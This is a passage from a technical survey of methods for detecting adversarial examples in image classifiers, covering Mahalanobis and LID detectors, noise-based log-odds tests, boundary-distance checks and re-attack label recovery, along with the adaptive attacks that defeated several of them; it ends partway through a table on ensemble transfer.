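all lead to softmax probabilities, whatever the common factor $h$, because $h$ cancels in Bayes' rule. Gaussian classes are one special case. A density detector depends on $h$, which controls how fast the density falls away from the data, and the softmax form puts no constraint on it.

The experimental support has a similar gap. Lee and colleagues classified test images by the nearest class mean and matched the accuracy of the softmax on CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number images. This shows that the means and the covariance separate the classes well, but it is weak evidence about the tails of the distributions, where the detector's threshold must be set.

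### Combining the layers

The working detector repeats the measurement at several depths of the network. Lee and colleagues take the output of each block of layers and average every channel over the image, which leaves one number per channel. Each layer has its own class means and covariance, and its score $M_\ell(x)$ is minus the squared distance to the nearest class. The final score is the weighted sum

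$$\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x).$$

A logistic regression, trained on examples of both normal and abnormal inputs, chooses the weights $\alpha_\ell$.

Before measuring each distance, the detector also shifts every pixel of the input by a tiny fixed amount to bring the features closer to the nearest class. This tends to widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs, presumably because normal ones move closer more easily.

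Lee and colleagues measured how much each step helped a CIFAR-10 network with the related task of rejecting house numbers. At a false positive rate of 5%, the distance in the last layer alone caught 54.5% of them. Adding the pixel shift raised this to 92.3%, combining layers instead raised it to 91.5%, and doing both raised it to 96.4%. Generative models of CIFAR-10 pixels gave this kind of image higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, so working in feature space looks like a large improvement. However, Lee and colleagues had tuned the detector on other house numbers, a requirement that *Why Should we Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2019) singles out. When they tuned it on FGSM attacks instead, it caught 75.8% of the house numbers.

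One weakness of the method as a test for attacks is that each layer uses the nearest class and ignores the predicted label. If an attacked image of a cat still has cat-like features in the early layers, those layers give it a normal score, and the detector doesn't use the mismatch between these features and the network's final label of dog.

As *Igeood* (2022) notes, the covariance matrix often has no inverse because the training features do not vary in some directions, and implementations then use a pseudo-inverse, which gives those directions a weight of zero. An input that differs from the training data in one of those directions should be infinitely far away, but the difference adds nothing to the computed distance, so the distance no longer matches the likelihood.

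### Counting how fast the neighbours accumulate

A Gaussian summarises a whole class by its mean and spread. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, instead use only the clean examples nearest to the input and compare their distances from it.

In a space of $m$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power $m$. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 4 in a plane and by 8 in ordinary space. If data points fill the space evenly, the number of points within a given radius grows at the same rate, so the growth rate reveals the dimension. Let $F(r)$ be the share of the data within distance $r$ of $x$. The local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, is the limit of $r F'(r)/F(r)$ as $r$ shrinks to zero. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

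$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)}.$$

The estimate is therefore 1 divided by the average logarithm. For neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms are 1.39, 0.69, 0.29 and 0. They average 0.59, so the estimate is 1.7. For neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the average is 0.12 and the estimate is 8.5. The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, but in the second all four lie near the edge, as points do in a high-dimensional ball.

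Ma and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of attack because clean images lie near a surface of fairly low dimension, while an attack can change every pixel and so is likely to move the image off that surface. The neighbours of an attacked image should then come from more than one such surface, and these surfaces together span more dimensions than any one of them.

The LID estimate also rises when a point is far from all its neighbours. Suppose a point lies on a line with its neighbours, at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The estimate is 1.7. If the point moves 5 units perpendicular to the line, the distances become 5.1, 5.4, 5.8 and 6.4, and the estimate rises to 8.1, even though the neighbours still lie on a one-dimensional line. A high LID may therefore simply mean that no clean example is very close.

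LID can distinguish between points that have the same density estimate. In an example by Ma and colleagues, an adversarial point and a normal one have the same kernel density, the same mean distance to their neighbours and the same number of neighbours within a fixed radius, but the LID estimate is 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the normal one.

To build a detector, Ma and colleagues compare each input with a random batch of 100 clean training images, using the 20 nearest for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the 30 nearest for SVHN. They compute one estimate for each layer of the network and feed them all to a logistic regression. Like Feinman and colleagues, they train it to separate attacked images from both clean images and images with random noise as large as the attack's changes.

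Such small batches make it doubtful that the nearest neighbours are meaningful. A random batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images has about ten from each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of any image, clean or attacked, usually include images from other classes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on so few examples but argue that the logistic regression makes up for it. Batches of 1,000 improved detection.

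They also found that LID separated attacked from clean CIFAR-10 images best at the last layer, the softmax output, and hardly at all in the convolutional layers. An idealised calculation suggests why. Suppose the network is certain about all 100 clean images, ten per class, and gives a new image probability $p$ for one class and $1-p$ for another, with $p$ above one half. Ten neighbours then lie at distance $\sqrt{2}(1-p)$ and the next ten at $\sqrt{2}\,p$, so the estimate is

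$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = \frac{2}{\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)},$$

which is 2 divided by the gap between the two highest logits. It is 0.4 for $p = 0.99$ and 10 for $p = 0.55$. At this layer, a high LID is nearly the same thing as an unsure prediction. That would make attacks like CW, which stop near a tie between two classes, easy to catch. It can't explain everything, because the detector also did well on a version of BIM that takes 50 steps and probably ends far beyond the decision boundary.

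### Detection rates depend on the attack used for training

On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues report that LID reaches AUROCs of 0.989 for CW and 0.824 for a single-step gradient attack similar to FGSM, while kernel density reaches 0.914 and 0.649. When Lee and colleagues ran LID on a more accurate CIFAR-10 network, the order reversed, with 0.822 for CW and 0.997 for FGSM. The networks and attack settings both differed, so a detector's AUROC in one paper doesn't reliably predict its AUROC in another.

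The most useful feature of Lee and colleagues' comparison is that they trained each logistic regression in two ways, once on the attack used in the test and once on FGSM only. These are their AUROCs for ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10:

| Attack in the test | Mahalanobis, trained on the same attack | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM | LID, trained on the same attack | LID, trained on FGSM |
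|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.954 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| CW | 0.958 | 0.939 | 0.822 | 0.775 |

The Mahalanobis detector beat LID in 23 of 24 comparisons across two types of network (ResNet and DenseNet), three datasets and four attacks, when both detectors were trained on the attack used for testing. LID won only on DeepFool with a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, by less than two points. But the Mahalanobis detector can do much worse on an attack it was not trained on. On SVHN with ResNet, its AUROC for DeepFool fell from 0.957 to 0.722 when it was trained only on FGSM.

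The size of an attack's pixel changes is a poor guide to how abnormal the features become. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the DeepFool images had the largest average L-infinity changes of any attack, more than four times those of CW, but they were still the hardest for the Mahalanobis detector to identify.

Several reviews divide detectors into supervised ones, which train on attacked data, and unsupervised ones, which use only clean data (Aldahdooh et al.). The Mahalanobis detector belongs partly to both groups because its means and covariances come from clean images and its layer weights from attacked ones. LID uses attacked images similarly.

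Training a detector on one attack can make it worse than chance on another. Lee and colleagues also tested a combination of kernel density and the classifier's confidence. When trained on FGSM alone, it had an AUROC for BIM on CIFAR-10 of 0.16 with ResNet and 0.03 with DenseNet. Both values are far below 0.5, so it usually rated clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. Ma and colleagues found the same reversal in a detector based on dropout uncertainty, which had an AUROC of 0.027 for the 50-step version of BIM. They suggest that this attack pushes images so far past the decision boundary that the predictions vary even less than on clean images. A detector that has learned to treat varying predictions as a sign of attack would then rate the clean images as more suspicious.

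Fitting only to clean data avoids this error, but the layers and their relative weights must then be guessed. Lee and colleagues' ablation shows how much that choice can matter, at least for foreign images.

### Features that the attacker can steer

In all these tests, the attacks targeted only the classifier and did not control where the image's features ended up. An attacker who knows about the detector can choose where they go, within the perturbation budget. A faint perturbation that changes the network's label also changes its features, and nothing in the Mahalanobis score prevents those features from landing near the mean of the wrong class. The input would then be like the point at (4, 0) in the two-Gaussian example, which neither density nor uncertainty flags.

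Lee and colleagues report no test against such an attacker. Their own pixel shift suggests that one might succeed, because it shows that the distance has a usable gradient and that small changes to the image can reduce the distance.

Ma and colleagues ran an adaptive test on 1,000 clean images from each dataset, using a CW attack designed to fool the classifier while lowering the LID in the layer before the softmax. The attack failed on 100% of the MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the SVHN images against a detector that used only that layer. It failed every time against the full detector. They concluded that adding LID to the attack's objective does not make detection harder.

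These failure rates are less reassuring than they look. In the test of the full detector, the attack tried to lower LID in only one layer, while the detector measured it in all of them. In the single-layer test, the attack may have failed almost completely because its search was poor. The set of nearest neighbours changes abruptly as the attack modifies an image, which makes the gradient of LID an unreliable guide. PixelDefend had also withstood its first adaptive test because the gradients were useless.

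Later work supports the less favourable reading. In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) list LID among the detectors that were significantly less effective under adaptive attack than their inventors had claimed. They cite the work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that also broke PixelDefend.

LID can fail even without an adaptive attacker. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found it ineffective against adversarial examples built to fool a different network, which an attacker can make without knowing the detector or the network it protects. In a second experiment, they varied how confidently the classifier misclassified the adversarial examples. They concluded from both experiments that LID has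 only a limited ability to characterise adversarial examples.

### The Mahalanobis distance in 2026

Both methods are still reference points, but newer work builds on the Mahalanobis distance. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* adapts Lee and colleagues' idea to detect adversarial examples, machine-written text, watermarks and false statements by language models. It criticizes the original method for using one covariance for all classes and for relying on ordinary averages, which are sensitive to bad training examples.

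The new version therefore gives each class its own covariance, built from a shared part and a class-specific part. It estimates them with the minimum covariance determinant, which uses only the subset of examples that lie most tightly together. At a common setting, this subset is just over half of the data, so even a large minority of corrupted training examples can't shift the estimates arbitrarily far. A lower limit on the variance in every direction keeps each covariance matrix invertible, so it needs no pseudo-inverse.

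With separate covariances, the term $\log|\Sigma|$ differs between classes, so the nearest class is not always the one with the highest density. The framework's scoring rule omits this term. Suppose two classes each have ten independent features, with a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 3 in the other, and an input is at a Euclidean distance of 3 from both means. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 9 to the narrow class and 1 to the wide one, but the log density is higher under the narrow class by about 7. A rule that takes the smallest distance therefore accepts inputs more readily near a widely spread class, even where that class's examples are sparse.

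This framework's robustness theorems bound the damage from corrupted examples in the data used to fit the means and covariances, but they don't cover attacks on new inputs after fitting. The last step again trains a classifier on the distances of both normal and abnormal examples, so the framework still depends on known attacks.

### Training a separate detector for each class

Yin and colleagues address the steering problem by including the adaptive attacker in training. They train $K$ detector networks, one per class. When the classifier labels an input as class $k$, only detector $h_k$ checks it. This detector only has to distinguish clean members of class $k$ from members of other classes that an attacker has altered to be labeled $k$, which is a narrower task than detecting attacks in general.

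The training objective for detector $k$ is

$$\min_{h_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(h_k(x+\delta), 0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x), 1\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the detector's error. For each image from another class, training first searches within the budget for the change $\delta$ that best fools the current detector, and then adjusts the detector to reject the result. Members of class $k$ stay unaltered. This asymmetry makes sense because an altered cat that still gets the label "cat" has not fooled anyone.

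The search doesn't require the altered image to fool the classifier as well as the detector. Because a real attack has to fool both, the detector trains against a wider set of images than a real attacker could use. Detectors that learned from FGSM failed on other attacks because they trained on a fixed collection of attacked images, which this detector never does.

The detectors are also linked to likelihood. If the perturbation budget were unlimited, the altered examples from other classes would come to resemble the clean members of class $k$, as fake images come to resemble real ones in a generative adversarial network. The limit stops this process early, and Yin and colleagues argue that the detector then retains information about the density of the class. They treat its output as an unnormalised joint log density of image and label. They can then drop the ordinary classifier, assign each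 input to the class whose detector gives the highest output, and reject the input if that output is low.

They tested single detectors against attacks stronger than those in training:

| Dataset and detectors | Budget (L-infinity) | AUROC under the training-strength attack | AUROC under a much longer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.9996 and 0.9997 (200 steps) | 0.9996 and 0.9997 (2,000 steps) |
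| CIFAR-10, first two classes | 8/255 | 0.923 and 0.955 (40 steps) | 0.920 and 0.950 (500 steps) |
| Restricted ImageNet, dogs | 0.02 | 0.972 (40 steps) | 0.969 (200 steps) |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories. Limited computing power restricted that test to one detector. In all three rows the attacker targeted the detector directly, which makes these numbers much more informative than the higher ones for Mahalanobis and LID. The AUROCs barely changed under longer attacks, which suggests that the detectors' performance wasn't merely due to the shorter attacks stopping too soon.

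The method does not give the performance guarantee that Yin and colleagues claim. Training uses PGD to approximate the search for the worst $\delta$, and an approximate search can't prove that no better attack exists. They also found that a PGD step size that had worked for training robust CIFAR-10 classifiers left their detectors without robustness.

The AUROC of a single detector also overstates the strength of the whole system. With ten classes, an attacker who doesn't care which wrong label the image gets has nine detectors to try. If each accepted 10% of the altered images and the nine attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 61% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the detectors used as a classifier had an error rate similar to that of an existing robust classifier, which got 53% of attacked images wrong at 8/255. Yin and colleagues do find that attacks on their system have to add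 more visible features of the wrong class.

They attacked the full system through the classifier alone, through the detectors alone, and through both together. On MNIST, the version with a separate classifier caught every attack on the classifier alone. The combined attack did the most damage to that version. Removing the classifier and using the detectors to assign the label worked better on MNIST, and also on CIFAR-10 at thresholds that rejected few clean images.

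To compare their method with the best earlier detector, they set the false positive rate to 5% and measured the average L2 change at which every attacked image got through. On MNIST, it rose from 3.68 to 5.65. A change of 5.65 is as large as shifting each of the 784 pixels by 0.2, which would be plainly visible. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 1.1 to 1.5, which is about the same as shifting every value by 7/255 and still hardly noticeable to people. To get this increase of about a third, the defender has to train and run ten extra networks.

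## Adding random noise and measuring distance to the decision boundary

The detectors described so far compare an input with clean data. Another group changes the input slightly, either by adding random noise or by moving it towards the nearest decision boundary, and records how the classifier's output changes. These detectors use clean data mainly to learn how the output normally changes.

### The log-odds test

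Adding noise to an attacked image sometimes restores its correct label, but Roth and colleagues found that this doesn't work in general. As they added noise, the true class gained probability faster than any other class the model hadn't predicted, but it never became the most probable class overall. They therefore used noise to detect attacks rather than to correct the label.

Their test looks at the gaps between logits. If the classifier predicts class $y$, the gap to a rival class $c$ is $G_{y,c}(x) = z_c(x) - z_y(x)$, which is negative because $y$ has the highest logit. Noise $\eta$ changes the gap by

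$$g_{y,c}(x,\eta) = G_{y,c}(x+\eta) - G_{y,c}(x).$$

A positive change means that the noise has moved the classifier towards $c$. This happens a little on clean images too, since noise tends to make a classifier less sure, and the amount depends on how easily the network confuses the two classes. The test therefore averages the change over many noisy copies and standardises it with the mean $\mu_{y,c}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{y,c}$ for clean images and that pair of classes:

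$$\bar g_{y,c}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[g_{y,c}(x,\eta)\big] - \mu_{y,c}}{\sigma_{y,c}}.$$

It flags the input if this score exceeds the threshold for any rival class.

Suppose a classifier labels an image "dog" and the logit for "cat" is 6 lower, so the gap is −6. The gap averages −2 over the noisy copies, a shift of 4 towards "cat". If clean images labelled "dog" shift by 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.8, the score is (4 − 0.5)/0.8, or about 4.4. "Dog" still leads by 2 on average under noise, so a detector that only counted label changes might well miss this image. The test also identifies "cat" as the likely true label.

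The reason to expect such a shift lies in feature space. Since logits are weighted sums of features, the change in the gap is

$$g_{y,c}(x,\eta) = (w_c - w_y) \cdot \big(\phi(x+\eta) - \phi(x)\big),$$

where $w_c$ and $w_y$ are the weights of the two classes. The most efficient way to turn a cat into a dog is to push the features along $w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{cat}}$. If noise partly undoes the attack, the features move back along the same line, and that is the movement the test measures. (How the features vary together under noise is a separate signal.) Roth and colleagues also mapped the surroundings of attacked images and found that they sit in a narrow cone, with the original class on every side.

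The full version uses uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise at several strengths, with 256 noisy copies for each combination, and takes a majority vote. One well-chosen kind of noise with fewer copies worked nearly as well and about ten times faster. These are the results against an iterated attack (PGD) that took no account of the detector:

| Data and network | False positive rate | Detection rate |
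|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, four-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet, five networks | 0.3% to 1.9% | 99.6% to 99.9% |

With an extra step that replaces the label of a flagged image, the wide ResNet got 92.7% of attacked images right, up from 2.6%, and still got 96.0% of clean ones right. A version of the same network trained on attacked images got 55.2% of attacked images and 87.3% of clean ones right.

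The detection test is only partly independent of the attack, although Roth and colleagues describe it as independent of any particular one. With ten classes, it has 90 thresholds, one for each ordered pair of classes, and they set these using held-out attacked images as well as clean ones. The test still worked fairly well on other attacks, detecting 96.1% for an L2 version of PGD at a false positive rate of 1.0%, and 91.6% for CW at 4.8%.

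They then tried an attack designed to get around the defence by searching for changes that would fool the classifier on average over noisy copies. Detection on the wide ResNet fell to 71.4% at a false positive rate of 4.5%. They considered this remarkably high, and it was by the standards of the day, since an earlier adaptive attack had evaded Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector 98% of the time.

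### Why ordinary attacks fail the test

Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explained these numbers by splitting the score into two parts. Let $L$ be the lead of the predicted class over a rival, which is the gap with its sign reversed. The average shift is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[g_{y,c}(x,\eta)\big] = L_{y,c}(x) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L_{y,c}(x+\eta)\big],$$

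the lead before noise minus the average lead under noise. An input can get a high score because its lead starts out unusually large or because noise wipes the lead out. Here are three invented images, all labelled "dog", with the same clean statistics as before:

| Image | Lead over "cat" before noise | Average lead under noise | Shift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.4 |
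| Just past the boundary | 0.2 | −3.8 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary in both respects | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The test detects both PGD and CW images, but for different reasons. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's lead for as long as it runs, which makes the classifier overconfident in the wrong label. CW images end up just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label.

Roth and colleagues' attack on their own detector made the wrong label more stable under noise but left it overconfident. Their 71.4% therefore measures how well the test detects overconfidence. The method does not rule out a mislabelled image like the one in the last row, whose confidence and reaction to noise are both ordinary.

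Such images were easy to find within the same budget of 8/255. When Tramèr and colleagues kept the confidence of their attacked CIFAR-10 images in the normal range, detection fell to 17% with one source of noise. With ten sources it fell to 10%, because the defender has to make each threshold more lenient to keep the overall false positive rate fixed. When they also controlled the reaction to noise, detection fell to 0% and the attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector therefore flagged attacked images less often than clean ones, which it sometimes flagged by mistake.

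Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently reached much the same result. They used a different CIFAR-10 network and let the attacker imitate the logits of clean images. At one of their four noise levels, the log-odds test performed as follows:

| Attack | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| CW, unaware of the detector | 96.6% | 99.9% |
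| CW, averaged over noisy copies | 3.6% | 48.8% |
| Imitation of clean logits | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The middle row resembles the adaptive attack that Roth and colleagues tried. Its success depended heavily on the noise level, and at the strongest noise the test still caught 77.6% of these images at 1% false positives. The test caught at most 2.2% of the imitation attack's images at any noise level.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried to make better use of the same logits by training a small neural network on each image's logits and the average logits of its noisy copies. The network detected ordinary attacks better than the original test but caught at most 1.6% of the imitations. After they retrained it on imitations, it caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false positive rate, but only 1.7% once the attacker took the retrained detector into account. After 25 rounds of alternating attack and retraining,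 the detector caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of new adaptive examples.

The assumption that adversarial examples are inherently fragile to noise failed because this fragility is a property of the examples that standard attacks happen to produce. Hosseini and colleagues explain that a classifier can classify well without separating clean from attacked logits, so nothing in its training keeps them apart.

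Their conclusion that logit statistics cannot be used for detection goes somewhat further than their experiments support. The classifier stayed the same through all 25 rounds, so the attacker could always steer its logits. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that logits are hard to imitate when the classifier has trained on attacked images, and they leave open how well the noise test would work on such a classifier. But much of the protection would then come from the classifier, and robust detection and robust classification are closely linked in theory.

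### How far random noise can reach

Noise can change the label of an attacked image only if it moves the image across a decision boundary. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, Huang, Wang and Wang (2019) worked out how close the boundary has to be for this to happen.

Suppose the boundary is flat near the image and lies at distance $d$, and the detector adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The probability that one noisy copy crosses is therefore $1 - \Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $t$. For $m$ copies, the probability that at least one crosses is

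$$1 - \Phi(d/\sigma)^m.$$

If each of $m$ independent noisy copies has at least a $1/m$ chance of crossing the decision boundary, the chance that at least one crosses is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. With 50 copies, this holds for inputs up to $2.05\sigma$ from the boundary.

Although $d$ is unknown, it can't be larger than the perturbation distance, because the clean and attacked images have different labels and the line between them must cross a boundary. The detector can therefore detect attacks with an L2 perturbation distance of at most $2.05\sigma$. Huang and colleagues set $\sigma = 0.05$ for CIFAR-10, which gives a limit of about 0.10. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this equals the L2 distance from shifting every value by about half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

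The probability falls off very quickly beyond the limit:

| Distance to the boundary | Chance that at least one of 50 noisy copies crosses |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.10 | 68% |
| 0.15 | 6.5% |
| 0.27 | About 2 in a million |

The last distance is the average that Roth and colleagues measured for clean CIFAR-10 images. Noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ has a length of about 2.8 on such an image, ten times the distance to the boundary, but little of the noise is in the direction of the boundary, so a clean image can be close to a boundary and still keep its label under noise.

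By the same calculation, noise of this strength would almost never change the label of the PGD images in Roth and colleagues' experiment, whose average distance was 0.37. The log-odds test could detect them because it measures the average movement of the logits, which depends on the classifier being curved around the image. Each theory fits the attacks it was designed for. One was designed for PGD images deep inside a narrow cone, and the other for images just past a boundary.

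Huang and colleagues record how much the predicted class's score changes in each noisy copy, relative to its original value. They summarise the changes by 17 quantiles, from the 10% to the 90% point, and train a standard classifier (a support vector machine) to separate clean from attacked images. They also recommend retraining the protected network on noisy images so that noise changes its scores for clean inputs less. Retraining lowers accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points. It raised the detection rate for CW on CIFAR-10 from 77.1% to 98.7% at a false positive rate of 5%.

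The results fit the theory only loosely. CW and DeepFool images were about 0.3 from their clean originals, three times the theoretical limit, but the detector caught 98.7% and 99.8% of them. This makes sense if those attacks stop just past the boundary, so that $d$ is far smaller than the perturbation distance. BIM images were well within the limit, at an L2 distance of 0.05, so at least one noisy copy should almost always cross the boundary, but the detector caught only 82.6% of them. Crossing the boundary is apparently not enough for detection, because some clean images also react strongly to noise.

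Huang and colleagues tried several ways to adapt an attack to their detector. Raising the average confidence score of the CW images from 0.73 to 0.97 reduced detection to 83.7% for a detector trained on BIM. Averaging a BIM attack over noise raised detection from 91.2% to 96.7%. They took that increase as a sign of resilience, but Tramèr and colleagues, discussing a different randomised defence, treat this kind of result as a warning that the attack is probably badly designed, because an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence should nearly always do better than one who ignores it.

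The most direct adaptive test attacked the detector and the classifier together, but it was run only on MNIST, where it left detection at 95.6%. The attack had to estimate gradients one pixel at a time, and the detector's randomness made the estimates too noisy to be useful, so the result is weak evidence, like PixelDefend's first adaptive test.

### Requiring a nearby boundary as well

An attacker can get past a noise test by pushing the image deeper into the region of the wrong class. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, noticed that this leaves the image unusually far from a decision boundary, since clean images tend to lie close to one. Their detector therefore checks both that the prediction stays the same under random noise and that the input lies close to a boundary.

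- The noise criterion compares the classifier's probabilities $h(x)$ before and after adding Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, using $\Delta = \|h(x) - h(x+\varepsilon)\|_1$, the sum of the absolute changes. It rejects the input if $\Delta$ is too large.
- The boundary criterion runs a gradient attack on the input it has received and counts the steps until the label changes. It does this once towards a chosen label and once towards any other label, and it rejects the input if either count is too high.

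They base the claim that clean images lie near a boundary on theoretical results about high-dimensional data, broadly similar to the one Gilmer and colleagues proved for spheres. Roth and colleagues made boundary measurements that also suggest this, but they thought the difference between clean and attacked images was too small to explain why their own test worked.

The two demands conflict for an attacker. An image just past the boundary is only a few steps from another label, but noise changes its prediction. Moving it deeper makes the prediction stable under noise but increases the number of steps needed to cross back. Yu and colleagues observed this on 1,000 ImageNet images. After about 100 steps of an attack designed to pass the noise criterion, $\Delta$ had fallen into the range of clean images. At about the same point, the number of steps needed to cross the boundary began to rise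 above that of clean images, and by attack step 400 the middle portions of the two distributions hardly overlapped.

They then built the strongest attack they could against all the criteria at once. The results below are for a version of PGD with three step sizes on ImageNet, at a false positive rate of 20%. The boundary criterion here is the one that targets a chosen label.

| Step size of the attack | Noise criterion alone | Boundary criterion alone | Full detector |
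|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the noise criterion fails, the boundary criterion catches more of the adversarial examples, and the full detector's detection rate never drops below 49%. Under comparable attacks, Feature Squeezing, a detector that checks whether the prediction changes when the image is simplified, caught almost none. The attacker had a large L-infinity budget of 0.1, enough to visibly distort the image. With a budget of 0.03, the lowest detection rate was 57%.

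That is a real improvement over the alternatives, but the detector is still not usable. If 100 of 1,000 inputs were adversarial, it would flag 49 of them along with 180 clean ones. Halving the false positive rate to 10% lowers the worst-case detection rate to 26%. Checking each clean image also takes about five seconds, nearly all of it spent on the gradient attack.

On CIFAR-10 the worst case was 37.4% at the same 20% false positive rate, and Yu and colleagues say both of their assumptions fail there. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the ImageNet network, and they expect lower-dimensional images to lie farther from a boundary. They advise using the detector only where both assumptions hold.

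Tramèr and colleagues broke this detector too, with an attack tailored to it, and they group it with the log-odds test as very similar in spirit. Clean images satisfy both of the detector's criteria, so Yu and colleagues cannot be strictly right that the two are mutually exclusive. A clean photograph of a dog is stable under noise and is also a few gradient steps away from some other label. The defense therefore depends on whether any point within the budget around a photograph of a cat has both properties and the label "dog". The experiments showed only that one search method had trouble finding such points, not that none exist.

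### Attacking the input a second time

Several other detectors also attack the input they receive, but they interpret the result the opposite way, treating an input as suspicious if its label changes too easily. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes three. Attack as Defense counts the steps a second attack needs and compares that number with the counts for known clean and attacked examples. Attackdist measures the length of the second perturbation. The third detector repeats the CW attack and counts its iterations. All three rely on the first attack having stopped very close to the boundary.

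Morimoto and colleagues measured how close adversarial examples can be to the decision boundary. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with each of seven methods, then used DeepFool to change the labels again. The table gives average L2 distances for four of the methods. LocalSearch, the only one listed that doesn't use gradients, changes a few pixels at a time and checks the classifier's output probabilities.

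| First attack | Distance from the clean image | Further distance needed to change the label again |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 0.157 | 0.0003 |
| BIM | 0.270 | 0.0005 |
| FGSM | 1.139 | 0.0032 |
| LocalSearch | 5.756 | 0.0194 |

In each case the second change was roughly 300 to 540 times smaller than the first. Even LocalSearch, which moved the images far, left them close to a boundary.

Roth and colleagues' PGD images, made by much the same method as the BIM images here, were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary, over 700 times as far as the BIM images. The networks differ, but the main reason is probably that Roth and colleagues' attack continued after the label changed. The BIM images moved so little overall that their attack must have stopped soon after the change. Distance to the boundary therefore depends largely on when the attacker stops, and a detector that flags only short distances,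 or only long ones, can miss attacks that stop at a different point. Even if a detector flagged both, Tramèr and colleagues conclude that an adaptive attack can place its images in the normal range between them, with ordinary confidence as well.

Morimoto and colleagues instead use the second attack to recover the original label. Their example is a car that detects an altered stop sign. Rejecting the image isn't enough, because the car still has to stop. Their method keeps attacking the altered image until its label changes, then takes the new label as the correct one. If the image lies just past the boundary with its original class, the smallest change that alters its label returns it to that class.

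Attacking an adversarial image again recovered the correct label for at least 91% of images in every combination of seven attacks, three datasets and three re-attack methods, as long as the first attack accepted any wrong label. The second change to the image did not have to reverse the first. For LocalSearch on CIFAR-10, the two changes were almost perpendicular, and the second still recovered the correct label 91% of the time.

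The method was less reliable when the first attack targeted a specific unlikely label. It recovered the true label for about 85% of CIFAR-10 images that BIM had pushed into the classifier's fifth most likely class, but for 12% with FGSM, which moves images in a straight line and left them much farther away. Morimoto and colleagues traced some of the failures to a third class between the wrong region and the original one, which the image entered instead.

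The method also cannot distinguish clean images from adversarial ones. It treats every input as adversarial and continues until the label changes, so it would replace a clean image's correct label with a wrong one. It therefore works only after a separate detector has picked out the adversarial images.

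## Comparing the responses of several classifiers

Some detectors run several classifiers on the same input, whereas a noise test runs one classifier on many altered copies of it. An attacker usually fits a perturbation to one classifier by following its gradients. A second classifier that learned the same task differently may still give the original label despite the perturbation. If two accurate classifiers rarely disagree on clean images, their disagreement is evidence of an attack.

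An attack transfers if an input built to fool one classifier also fools another. The transfer rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that transfer. A detector that compares the classifiers' labels misses an attack only if both classifiers give the same wrong label, so the relevant rate for the detector is the share of examples that cause this. If one classifier labels an altered image of a cat "dog" and another labels it "frog", the attack has transferred, but the detector still flags the image because the labels differ.

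### How often attacks transfer

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* measured transfer between variants of one small digit classifier. The variants differ in where an autoencoder cleans the data: at the input, after the first layer, after the second layer, or at several of these places. A CW attack on the variant with all three autoencoders fooled that variant 97.7% of the time. These are the results when the same images went to the other variants:

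| Autoencoders in use | Gradient similarity | Attack success |
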